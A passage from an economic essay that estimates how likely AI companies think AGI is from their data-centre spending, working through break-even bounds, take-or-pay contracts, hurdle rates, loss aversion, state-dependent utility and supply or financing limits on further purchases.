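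Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, reaches a similar conclusion. Chang and Chan report his estimate that a gigawatt of data centre costs about $80 billion, that announced projects worldwide total nearly 100 gigawatts, and that the resulting $8 trillion needs at least $800 billion a year of profit to break even. The $800 billion is 10 percent of the outlay, so it looks like a return on capital with depreciation already deducted. If everything bought with the $8 trillion wore out in five years, depreciation would add another $1.6 trillion a year. That figure is too high, since buildings and power connections last longer than chips, but the profit needed to break even still depends heavily on whether it is measured before or after depreciation.

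On the after-depreciation reading, AWS and Google Cloud together now earn about $116 billion a year, nearly double the rate of a year earlier. At that pace, their profit would reach roughly $800 billion in three more years. If it instead grew at 40 percent a year, the rate at which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS's sales to grow in 2027 and 2028, reaching that level would take almost six years. Some of the profit also has to pay for the equipment they already own.

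A less favourable test starts from what the final customers pay. Peterson notes that OpenAI reported annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025 on about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, or $10.5 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI passed all of this revenue to the data centre owners, they would receive about $40 billion per gigawatt over five years, discounted at 10 percent, against Krishna's cost of $80 billion. In the units of the running example, *v0* is 50, and with an AGI payoff of 400 the lower bound is 14.3 percent. Even before running costs, revenue per gigawatt would have to double for the investment to break even without AGI. It might do so, because OpenAI uses much of its capacity for research that doesn't yet earn revenue.

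A defensible range for *v0* therefore runs from about 50 to 150, so it could be below or above the cost. I don't think this refutes Cahn, because his claim concerned proposals many times larger than what firms have installed, and firms must sell each further gigawatt to less eager customers. But anyone who claims that only AGI can explain the capacity already bought now has to argue for that unit by unit. Krishna gives today's language models a 0 to 1 percent chance of leading to AGI. At 1 percent, a buyer who stands to lose 40 would need a gain of 3,960, so his scepticism about the build-out follows easily from his own numbers. The people who are building may disagree with him about *v0* rather than about AGI.

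### How much revenue is enough

Arguments of this kind usually end with a very large number and an invitation to find it absurd. Peterson's calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic is a useful warning about such numbers. He takes their valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion as given and works backwards to the revenue that would justify them:

valuation = sum over ten years of (revenue × cash margin) / (1 + *r*)^*t* + present value of all later cash flows

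Here *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the year. Revenue grows at a constant rate from its current level, the cash margin rises steadily from −10 percent to a mature level, and cash flows after year ten grow by 2 percent a year. Revenue in year ten is the unknown.

| Discount rate | Mature cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,321bn | $1,469bn | $2.79tn |
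| 15% | 40% | $797bn | $879bn | $1.68tn |
| 10% | 25% | $571bn | $638bn | $1.21tn |
| 10% | 40% | $347bn | $386bn | $733bn |

The requirement falls by almost three quarters from the top row to the bottom one, without any change in beliefs about AGI. The discount rate has such a large effect because roughly three quarters of the value in the top row comes from cash flows after year ten. If customers worldwide spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036, a figure Peterson picks for illustration, the two companies would need 56 percent of it in the top row and 15 percent in the bottom one.

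Neither revenue figure is easy to reach by selling subscriptions. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year, so OpenAI would still need about $295 billion a year from usage fees in the mild case and $1.27 trillion in the demanding one. If an observer thinks $295 billion is plausible without AGI but $1.27 trillion is not, the choice of discount rate will determine which of two opposite conclusions they draw about investors' beliefs. Peterson doesn't claim to know what investors expected, and he studies the companies that rent computing capacity, not the ones that own it. But the owners' *v0* depends largely on whether those companies can pay the rent.

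### When someone else bears the loss

Cloud companies often point to their backlogs, which are contracted revenue for services they have not yet delivered. Microsoft reports a backlog of $677 billion in *FY27 Q1*. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $567.7 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. AWS's backlog is $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call. These contracts are the best evidence that the owners could expect a high *v0*, but backlogs measure revenue rather than profit, and their value depends on whether customers can pay.

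Some of the largest customers are AI developers whose own funding may depend on hopes for AGI. Peterson cites Reuters reporting, based on a confidential prospectus, that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. About 80 percent of these either can't be canceled or require Anthropic to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. The obligations average about $52 billion a year, slightly more than the annual revenue rate Anthropic announced in May 2026. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. OpenAI, in a private presentation reported by the *Financial Times*, projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Investors will have to supply that money, and some of it will reach the cloud companies as revenue.

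An agreement to pay regardless of use is called take-or-pay, and it changes what the builder's spending reveals. Suppose a builder installs the unit costing 100 for a customer who promises payments worth 110 in present value. If AGI arrives, the customer pays. If it doesn't, the customer goes bankrupt with probability *d*, and the builder can rent the unit to others for only 60. The builder breaks even or better if

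110 − 50 × (1 − *p*) × *d* ≥ 100,

that is, if the chance of no AGI *and* a bankrupt customer is at most 20 percent. A builder who is certain that AGI won't come will still build if it puts the chance of bankruptcy at 20 percent or less. One who thinks the customer is doomed without AGI must put AGI at 80 percent or more, because it bears a loss of 40 for a gain of only 10. An outsider who doesn't know the builder's view of the customer can't tell these two apart. The spending limits a belief about solvency, and AGI comes into it only through the customer's prospects.

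Prepayment weakens the inference further. If the customer pays 40 of the 110 in advance, the builder recovers its 100 even when the customer goes bankrupt, so its decision to build is not evidence of what it believes about AGI.

The risk has now moved to the customer, and what the deal implies about the customer's beliefs depends on how much it can lose. With the same payoffs, the customer would gain 290 if AGI arrives and lose 50 if it doesn't, which implies a probability of at least 14.7 percent if it bears the whole loss. If its shareholders have only 20 at stake, the minimum drops to 6.5 percent, and lenders or landlords absorb the other 30.

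Because of leases and guarantees, the company that records capex may not be the one that bears the risk. Rijo reports that Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that haven't started, and has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. A developer who builds under such a guarantee records the capex but needs only to trust Alphabet to honour it, while Alphabet carries a risk that its own capex omits. Suppliers may also own part of their customers. Amazon booked $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, so if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose money as both a shareholder and a supplier. Someone estimating beliefs from capex should first work out who loses money if a data centre goes unused.

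### Who keeps the value of AGI

The owner of a unit may collect only a small part of what AGI is worth to everyone else. Comparing a proposed *v1* with global wages shows how much owners would have to collect. A reader's comment under Cahn's essay puts those wages at roughly $55 trillion a year, which is precise enough for an order-of-magnitude check. Suppose 100 gigawatts of capacity costs $8 trillion, as Krishna estimates, and lasts five years. At a 10 percent discount rate, each 100 spent on capacity would be worth 400 only if its owners collected the equivalent of about 15 percent of global wages every year. A payoff of 200 would require 8 percent, and 1,000 would require 38 percent.

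Each unit's share of the same total is much larger when there is less capacity. With only 25 gigawatts, about 10 percent of global wages would make each unit worth 1,000. Global wages aren't a strict ceiling, since AGI could do work that nobody now pays for. Still, this suggests that 1,000 is a generous upper limit if all the announced projects go ahead, but less generous if AGI arrives while machines are scarce.

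Scarcity might not last. High rents would draw in new capacity until a unit earned little more than it cost, and AGI could speed this up by designing better chips. A firm holding older chips might then earn less than it would have without AGI. AGI that ran well on modest hardware would have much the same effect.

Competition between models threatens model developers more than owners of computing capacity. Peterson draws on the economist David Teece's argument that profits from a new technology often go to whoever controls the assets needed to sell it. Computing capacity is such an asset. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may lower the prices OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, but they still need chips to run on. Jassy expects six to eight evenly matched frontier models within two or three years, according to 鲍, and Amazon rents out access to several at once. Meta builds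 its own models and data centres, so cheaper rival models would hurt its model business but not its data centres.

Falling prices can still affect the owner. Peterson calculates that the volume of text processed by OpenAI's models on the cloud company Vercel's platform nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while its value at published prices grew by only about 15 percent. One month on one platform is weak evidence, but usage can clearly grow much faster than revenue.

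Governments might also take a share. An ordinary profit tax that refunds losses at the same rate shrinks gains and losses by the same proportion, so the bound doesn't change. A windfall tax or a seizure would reduce only the payoff with AGI, so a firm that expects either and still buys must be more confident of AGI. If the firm expects a windfall tax to take half its gain, *G* drops from 300 to 150 and the lower bound rises from 11.8 to 21.1 percent. If it instead expects a one-in-four chance that the state will seize the unit without compensation once AGI arrives, the expected AGI payoff falls to 300 and the bound rises to 16.7 percent.

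The lower bound uses the highest defensible payoffs, so taxes and competition raise it only if there is evidence that the firm expected them. At the low end of the payoff range, they count even without such evidence. I would let *v1* fall to 100 or below there, so that even certainty about AGI wouldn't make the next unit worth buying.

### The cost of lacking capacity

Executives often defend the spending by describing what would happen without it. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that surplus infrastructure would have other uses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little was the greater risk. Jassy argued on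 Amazon's October 2026 call that the company had to invest to keep its lead.

These statements are self-interested, since each man was justifying his own budget, but the reasoning is sound. Let *K* be the existing profit that the firm would lose if AGI arrived and it lacked the unit, beyond anything already in *v1*. The bound becomes

*p* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *G* + *K*)

In the running example, a *K* of 400 raises the total gain from 300 to 700 and cuts the lower bound from 11.8 to 5.4 percent. If the next unit would protect just as much, the upper bound also falls, from 13.8 to 6.2 percent. The fear of missing AGI can therefore explain spending that would otherwise seem to require twice as much confidence in AGI.

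The German investor article *Meta Aktienanalyse* (2026) puts Meta's market value at about $1.6 trillion. If Meta would lose all of that value without capacity when AGI arrived, and keep all of it with capacity, then risking the $200 billion Zuckerberg cites makes sense at an AGI probability of 11.1 percent or more. If the spending would save only half of the value, the threshold is 20 percent. If it would save all of the value and half of the $200 billion could be recovered through other uses, as Pichai suggests for Alphabet, the threshold is 5.9 percent.

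Much of *K* is profit that a rival would gain, so it cancels out across the industry. An analyst who treats the big technology firms as a single investor will leave it out and overestimate how confident each firm needs to be. A version of *K* also exists without AGI. Jassy says that customers take up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon can install it, and a cloud company that runs short will lose some of them to a competitor, which raises *v0*.

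### High profits without AGI, and AGI without high profits

So far the example has treated AGI as the event that makes a unit worth 400, but the firm is betting on high profit. The purchase implies that the firm sees at least an 11.8 percent chance of a boom in demand for its capacity, and that boom might come from coding assistants and customer-service software that fall well short of AGI.

Write *a* for the chance of a boom if AGI arrives and *b* for the chance of one if it doesn't. The purchase then requires

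*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* ≥ 11.8%

If *a* is 80 percent and *b*, the chance of a boom without AGI, is zero, the firm must assign AGI a probability of at least 14.7 percent. If *b* is 5 percent, that lower bound falls to 9 percent. Once *b* reaches 11.8 percent, the lower bound is zero, and the purchase is evidence only of optimism about AI sales. Wachter and Wachter's decision to estimate the size of a productivity boom and leave out AGI therefore seems sensible.

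Investment can even imply an upper bound on a firm's belief in AGI rather than a lower one. A firm might expect AGI to make computing so cheap that its own profits would have only a 5 percent chance of booming, against 20 percent if AI keeps improving without reaching AGI. That firm will buy the unit only if it thinks AGI is less than about 55 percent likely.

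## Allowing for unknown risk attitudes and required returns

The bounds so far assume that the firm is risk-neutral, which few companies are. Let *w* be the loss weight, meaning how heavily the decision-maker counts a dollar lost against a dollar gained. A risk-neutral firm has a weight of 1, a cautious one has a higher weight, and an eager one has a lower weight. Including the weight in the earlier odds condition gives

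*p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ *w* × *L* / *G*

In the running example, the firm risks 40 to gain 300. A weight of 0.5 on losses gives a lower bound of 6.3 percent, a weight of 1 gives the familiar 11.8 percent, and a weight of 2.25 gives 23.1 percent. The 2.25 figure is a well-known laboratory estimate from people's choices between modest gambles. A board approving a data centre may weigh losses differently, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how a cautious decision-maker behaves.

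The same weight applies to the next unit, which the firm declined, so a weight of 2.25 raises the upper bound from 13.8 to 26.6 percent. An outsider who knew every payoff exactly, but knew only that the weight was between 0.5 and 2.25, would therefore get an interval of 6.3 to 26.6 percent instead of 11.8 to 13.8 percent.

### How the uncertainties multiply

The required odds equal the weight times the loss, divided by the gain, so uncertainties about the three multiply. In the earlier illustrative ranges, the loss runs from 10 to 60, a factor of 6, and the gain from 100 to 900, a factor of 9. The weight can vary by a factor of 4.5. Together, the required odds can vary by a factor of 243, from 1:180 to 1.35:1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.6 percent and 57 percent.

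Only the 0.6 percent is a valid lower bound. The firm would need to be 57 percent confident if it stood to lose 60, stood to gain only 100 and disliked losses intensely, but an outsider doesn't know that the firm is in that position. The 57 percent isn't an upper bound either, because an upper bound can come only from a unit the firm declined.

The claim that the loss, the gain and the weight are unlikely to be at their extremes together is a further assumption about how they are related, and it needs its own defence. An overconfident chief executive might well exaggerate the gain, play down the loss and worry little about risk at the same time.

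The factor of 243 would fall to 54 if we knew the weight exactly, or to 27 if we knew the gain exactly. The weight also can't create a lower bound where none exists, for example when ordinary cloud revenue might cover the cost.

### What managers stand to gain and lose

The weight depends on the people who approve the spending, whose interests differ from the company's. Share options gain value when the share price rises, but their holder can lose no more than the options are worth. A manager whose pay gives them 1 percent of any gain and takes away half a percent of any loss has a weight of 0.5. A second manager also gets 1 percent of the gain, or 3 in the running example, but would lose a job worth 0.9 to them if the unit lost money. This manager needs odds of 0.9 to 3, which is equivalent to a weight of 2.25.

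Founder control can raise or lower the weight. A founder with a controlling vote, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, has little reason to fear dismissal. But founders often keep much of their wealth in the company's shares, so they can't spread their risk as an ordinary shareholder can. They may also want to be the person who built AGI. If a founder values that as much as the 300 of profit, they will accept half the odds they would otherwise require, as if their weight were 0.5.

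Overconfidence matters only if it concerns the payoffs, because the aim is to find out how likely executives think AGI is, even if they overestimate the chance. An executive who overestimates the gain will invest at a lower probability of AGI than they otherwise would. The range for *G* should account for this, and also lowering the weight would count it twice.

Graham's *Presidential Address* (2022) finds that the textbook account, in which managers maximise shareholder value and form rational expectations, only partly fits how companies decide. Its surveys of chief financial officers indicate that companies rely on miscalibrated internal forecasts, which they trust only about two years ahead. Investing in a chip that lasts five years therefore requires forecasts for three years in which finance chiefs have little confidence. The surveys cover companies in general, so they don't show whether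 AI firms expect too much or too little.

They also find that corporate goals increasingly emphasise revenue. This is consistent with empire-building, in which managers expand a company because they enjoy running a larger one, though pursuing revenue can also be a sensible way to increase profit. Suppose a manager values the extra size at 10 per unit, whether or not AGI arrives. The loss then falls from 40 to 30, the gain rises from 300 to 310, and the lower bound drops from 11.8 to 8.8 percent. If the manager values the extra size at 40 per unit, the lower bound is zero.

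Risk neutrality is an incautious assumption for a lower bound, even though most investors dislike risk. Assuming a weight of at least 1 excludes decision-makers who would invest with little confidence in AGI, and they determine how low the bound must go. The range should therefore include weights below 1 unless there is evidence that the people in charge bear their full share of losses.

None of this evidence measures the weight of any AI firm's board, so the floor of 0.5 is a judgement. With the payoffs of the running example, the purchase implies at least a 5 percent chance of AGI if the weight is 0.39 or more. It implies at least a 10 percent chance only if the weight is 0.83 or more. A constant weight also can't describe a loss large enough to threaten the firm's survival. The prospect of such a loss limits spending in a different way.

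### The return that firms demand

The required return has been hidden inside *v0* and *v1*, which are present values. To see its effect, take equipment that costs 100, lasts five years, and earns 18 a year without AGI or 120 a year with it. For simplicity, AGI either arrives at the start or doesn't arrive within the five years. Let *R* be the constant yearly income that would repay the 100 and provide the required return. Writing the payoffs as yearly incomes turns the lower bound into

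*p* ≥ (*R* − 18) / (120 − 18)

| Required return | Yearly income needed (*R*) | *v0* | *v1* | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.4 | 68 | 455 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 29.8 | 60 | 402 | 11.6% |
| 25% | 37.2 | 48 | 323 | 18.8% |

The same purchase implies more than twice as much confidence at the highest required return as at the lowest, and the firm's accounts don't show which one it used.

Companies call the return they demand from new projects a hurdle rate or discount rate. In textbooks it equals the cost of capital, which is the return lenders and shareholders expect. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, tested this by reading transcripts of companies' quarterly calls with investment analysts. Across about 7,000 observations from 3,000 firms, discount rates averaged 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. Among US firms, the gap grew from 3 points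 in 2002 to 5 points in 2020.

These stated rates seem to guide real decisions. When a firm raised its discount rate, its investment fell the following year, and firms with higher rates earned higher returns on later projects. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a related set of slides, quotes the software company Intuit as saying in 2014 that it required a 15 percent return although its cost of capital was about 9 or 9.5 percent. In the five-year example, an outsider who used 9.5 percent for such a firm would get a lower bound of 7.9 percent instead of 11.6 percent.

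The 7.9 percent bound would still be valid but weaker than necessary. When the hurdle rate is unknown, an analyst should calculate the lower bound with the lowest rate the firm could plausibly have used. The evidence on that rate is mixed for the largest technology firms. Gormsen and Huber find larger gaps among firms that face little competition or high firm-specific risk, which suggests a high rate, but plentiful cash and a shortage of better projects suggest a low one.

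A firm may also use a lower hurdle rate for AI than for its other investments. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, argue that companies add a premium to their cost of capital because investing now means giving up the option to wait. A firm that expects to lose the AI race by waiting has little reason to add that premium. Gormsen and Huber report a similar practice in energy, where some of the largest companies have applied lower discount rates to their greener divisions since 2016.

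Most firms change their discount rates less than once in five years, so a general fall in hurdle rates probably doesn't explain the sudden rise in AI spending. A lower hurdle rate for AI projects alone could explain some of it, and would not show up in a company-wide average.

### Counting risk twice

A high hurdle rate may already reflect the risk that AGI won't arrive. Suppose a firm normally requires a 10 percent return but requires 25 percent from AI equipment solely because of this risk. The lower bound for the five-year equipment is then 18.8 percent. An analyst who also applied a loss weight of 2.25 would adjust for the same risk twice and get 34.3 percent.

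Firms can also penalise the same risk twice. The Association for Financial Professionals surveyed 295 treasury and finance practitioners for its report on the cost of capital (AFP, 2026). AFP's *Calibrate your hurdle rate with the latest research on cost of capital* reports that 63 percent examine pessimistic scenarios, 52 percent build cushions into their projections and 48 percent raise the hurdle rate for risk. These shares add up to 163 percent, so many respondents must use at least two of the methods. If a firm did penalise the same risk twice before it bought, its purchase implies more confidence in AGI, and the analyst should include both penalties. Without evidence that it did, the lower bound can't rely on both.

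The mistake can also push the bound down. If a firm accepts a 10 percent return because it is relaxed about risk, also applying a weight of 0.5 for that attitude may count it twice. Using both gives 4.3 percent for the five-year equipment instead of 8.2 percent. The lower figure is safe but may be too weak, so both are worth reporting.

### When AGI changes what money is worth

Even if an analyst knew the payoffs, the required return and the loss weight, a dollar might not be worth the same to the decision-maker after AGI as before. It could be worth more if AGI destroyed their other income or created exceptional new investments, and less if goods became very cheap or the things they wanted were no longer for sale. This change in value differs from a tax or seizure, which reduces the number of dollars received.

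Let *m* be the value of a dollar after AGI relative to a dollar without AGI. The buying condition becomes

*m* × *p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ *w* × *L* / *G*

The purchase limits only the product on the left. With a loss weight of 1 and the payoffs of the running example, the lower bound is 11.8 percent if *m* is 1. It falls to 1.3 percent if a dollar is worth ten times as much after AGI, and rises to 57.1 percent if a dollar is worth a tenth as much.

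More purchases wouldn't separate *p* from *m*. In standard decision theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by how much the person values what they get in it, then adding the products. Suppose one person gives AGI a 10 percent chance and another gives it 40 percent. If the second values money a quarter as much as the first does after AGI and 1.5 times as much without it, every product stays the same, so the two make identical choices about every possible bet. This is the classical problem of state-dependent utility. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices, conceded in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

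*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. If it is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same purchase implies that she thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovery.

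In the extreme case, a person's bets reveal nothing about how likely she thinks an outcome is, because money would be worthless to her if it happened. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win, but regards his victory as such a disaster that she wouldn't care about money afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so an observer would wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose. An investor who expects AGI to make money pointless would likewise have no financial reason to buy data centres, and could seem to doubt that AGI is coming.

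An investor's other assets and income can have a similar effect. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely might still buy AI shares as a hedge against losing their job to it. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a forum post, quotes the economist Noah Smith's argument that the risk of a bet depends mainly on how it relates to everything else the bettor has. A company might likewise invest in AI because AGI would threaten its existing profits. An analyst who has already counted those profits in *K* should not count them again in *m*.

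An observer can detect some changes in attitude from a person's choices. In another of Baccelli's examples, a husband becomes more cautious about money if his wife's operation fails. When the prize is 100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10 percent chance and can occur only if the operation succeeds than bet on the operation failing, which has a 50 percent chance. When the prize is 9, he prefers to bet on failure. An observer can tell from this reversal that his choices don't reveal his beliefs in the usual way.

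Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank, in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, propose a test that could detect such cases. The test uses bets to find the amount of money whose value is midway between those of two other amounts, and requires that bets on a different event give the same midpoint. However, if AGI halved the value of every dollar, the midpoints would not change, so the test would not detect the error in the implied probability.

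We can safely assume that *m* is 1 when predicting a firm's next chip order, but not when treating its spending as evidence about AGI. The assumption doesn't affect the prediction because every pair of beliefs and values that fits the firm's choices predicts the same order.

Paying executives for accurate forecasts doesn't remove the problem either. The quadratic scoring rule, a common method, pays more the closer a stated probability is to the outcome. Tsakas shows that even a risk-neutral person will distort their answer if money is worth more to them in one outcome than in another. For example, an executive who gives AGI a 20 percent chance, but would value a dollar half as much after it, maximizes the expected value of the payment by reporting 11.1 percent.

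### Identifying the belief through a proxy

Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The researcher asks his wife how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't. Each answer earns a payment only if its condition comes true, so all the possible payments for that answer come in the same situation. A difference in how much money is worth to her in the two situations therefore can't distort her answer.

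Suppose she answers 80 percent and 40 percent. Since his overall chance of getting the drug is 50 percent, she must think he has a 25 percent chance of recovering, because 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 20, or 5 percent. Dividing by the 50 percent chance of getting the placebo gives 10 percent, the chance of recovery she would have given him without the trial.

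This works under four conditions:

- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether he had the drug.
- One result of the trial, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts the known probability of each result.
- She thinks the drug affects his chance of recovery. (With more than two outcomes, this condition is more demanding.)

The first three are assumptions that ordinary choices can't test. Tsakas compares this with instrumental variables, a statistical method that also replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend.

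A researcher could build such a proxy for AGI by mixing expert forecasts of whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2031 with forecasts made by tossing a coin. Suppose she shows a company director a forecast that predicts AGI, and tells him truthfully that half of the forecasts predicting AGI came from experts. He says there is a 70 percent chance that this one came from an expert if AGI arrives, and a 45 percent chance if it doesn't. By the same arithmetic as before, his probability of AGI before he saw the forecast was 12 percent.

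The estimate is sensitive to small changes in his answer. If he had said 43 percent instead of 45, his implied probability would be 15.6 percent, and if he had said 47 percent, it would be 7.8 percent. The payments also could not be made until 2031, would require an agreed definition of AGI, and would have to still be worth something to him if AGI had arrived. Even a perfect answer would reveal only one director's belief, which may not be the belief that led the company to invest.

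Existing spending records offer no obvious substitute. Chip export rules and grid connections may be related to AGI, but they affect a company's profits whether or not AGI arrives, so they fail the first condition. A lottery avoids that problem but is unrelated to AGI. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) suggests two other kinds of proxy. One requires the researcher to influence the event at random, which is hardly practical for AGI. The other requires sampling from a population, as when a drug company's chief executive estimates how many patients a medicine will cure, but AGI has no such population.

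AI companies have some influence over when AGI arrives. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, reports that existing research treats the problem as solvable only when the decision-maker can affect the outcome, a view he disputes. For capex, this influence adds another unknown, because we can't tell from a chip purchase whether the company bought the chips because it expects AGI or because it hopes they will bring AGI closer.

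Without a proxy, an analyst has to assume a range for *m*. If a dollar after AGI could be worth between half and twice as much as a dollar without it, the range of required odds would widen from a factor of 243 to a factor of 972, and the lowest bound would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 percent. If *m* could be arbitrarily large, the lower bound would be zero.

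## Checking whether restraint in spending gives an upper bound

An upper bound on a firm's belief in AGI depends on a purchase the firm didn't make. Informally, the argument is that AI companies would spend far more if they believed their own forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in an interview that Ma (2026) dates to 13 February 2026. Amodei described a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that AI would amount to a country of geniuses in a data centre within one to three years. Patel answered that anyone who believed this would want the biggest data centre they could get, and that Anthropic's caution made more sense for someone with moderate timelines.

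In the running example, the next unit costs 100 and would earn 55 without AGI or 380 with it. A firm that gave AGI a 50 percent chance would expect the unit to earn 217.5. By Patel's reasoning, a firm that doesn't buy the unit must think the chance of AGI is 13.8 percent or less. But this follows only if the firm was able to buy the unit, could have survived the loss if AGI didn't arrive, and had no reason to buy later instead.

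### Shortages of chips, memory and power

If suppliers will sell a firm only ten units, it will own ten whether it puts the probability of AGI at 12 percent or 100 percent. The upper bound therefore returns to 100 percent, and the lower bound does not change.

Alphabet has said for much of 2026 that it is in this position. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Sundar Pichai told analysts that the company was "compute constrained in the near term" and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in July finance chief Anat Ashkenazi still described supply as constrained and noted that she had said so for several quarters in a row. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that industry-wide bottlenecks in advanced chips and data-centre power persisted in October.

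A unit of capacity needs all of its parts, so a late grid connection or a refused building permit can hold up spending just as a chip shortage can. Alphabet plans to put about 60 percent of its 2026 capex into servers and 40 percent into data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). If it couldn't get the buildings, it would have little use for more servers, and an observer who saw only that chips were available would wrongly conclude that it was free to expand.

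Executives have a reason to blame shortages, since shareholders like to hear that revenue would have been even higher with more machines. Alphabet's supply also can't have been completely fixed, because the company raised its 2026 capex forecast from $180–190 billion in April to $195–205 billion in July, but some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more equipment.

A shortage that raises prices weakens the upper bound less than rationing does. ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*, a Russian article on Microsoft's results, reports that chief executive Satya Nadella blamed weak sales of personal computers on a memory-chip shortage that had made the computers expensive. Servers need memory too. If a shortage raises the cost of the next unit from 100 to 120 but the firm can buy as many as it likes at that price, the upper bound rises from 13.8 to 20 percent.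 It returns to 100 percent only if the firm can't get the unit at any price it could pay.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that the industry faces a "real dilemma", because data centres can take several years to set up and companies must commit to them before knowing how fast AI's economic value will grow. Much of the capex in 2026 therefore results from earlier decisions. A company that is short of machines this quarter may still be able to choose how many to order for 2028, so its new orders are better evidence of restraint than its current spending.

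Even orders can be limited by supply. When Amodei raised the question of why Anthropic hadn't signed up for $10 trillion of computing capacity starting in mid-2027, his first answer was that nobody could produce that much. But the upper bound depends on whether Anthropic could buy slightly more than it has ordered, and his answer doesn't show that suppliers would refuse to sell it that.

### Whether money is the limit

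Finance became a more plausible limit on spending in 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, and was minus $9.1 billion in the third. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company had raised $84.8 billion in equity in June to pay for AI infrastructure, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway.

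But a company that raises outside money isn't necessarily short of it. According to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter and ended it with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. Those holdings would pay for about five more quarters of capex at the third quarter's rate of $51.4 billion, even if the business brought in nothing. Alphabet has debts and other uses for the money, but it could clearly have paid for the next unit of capex.

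Investors may still make further spending expensive. Alphabet lost over $280 billion of market value when its shares fell by more than 11 percent after its third-quarter results. Slow growth in search advertising was one cause, so spending can't account for the whole fall. If managers think each further unit will cost shareholders an extra 20 through a lower share price or higher borrowing costs, the upper bound rises to 20 percent, just as it does when chips cost 20 more.

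Microsoft provides a cleaner test because it had cash to spare. *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company told investors in July to expect more than $50 billion of capex in the following quarter, then spent $45.2 billion. Its free cash flow was $18.6 billion, so it could have spent another $5 billion and still kept free cash flow positive, as it had committed to do. According to ServerNews, finance chief Amy Hood said Microsoft hadn't used its access to debt markets.

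Finance therefore doesn't explain the shortfall, but that doesn't mean Microsoft chose to spend less. If equipment arrived late, the shortfall isn't evidence of Microsoft's view of AGI. If managers cancelled orders they could have kept, the cancelled units would give an upper bound. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the quarter's capex went on short-lived assets. ServerNews puts the share at two-thirds in the previous three quarters. Microsoft may have been filling buildings it already had, or favouring equipment that pays for itself quickly, and it could have done either without doubting that AGI is coming.

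### Losses that a firm could not survive

A firm with access to chips, power and credit may still stop buying because another unit could bankrupt it. Suppose a firm can absorb a loss of 400 and will lose 40 on each unit if AGI doesn't arrive. If it refuses to take any risk of bankruptcy, it will buy at most ten units, even if it puts the probability of AGI at 90 percent and so expects a profit of 266 on each. A rival that could absorb 4,000 could buy a hundred with the same payoffs and beliefs, so the difference in their purchases would reflect only their finances.

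A slightly less strict rule restores a weak upper bound. If the firm accepts up to a 5 percent chance of bankruptcy, it will buy an eleventh unit when it believes AGI is at least 95 percent likely. Stopping at ten then implies that it believes AGI is less than 95 percent likely.

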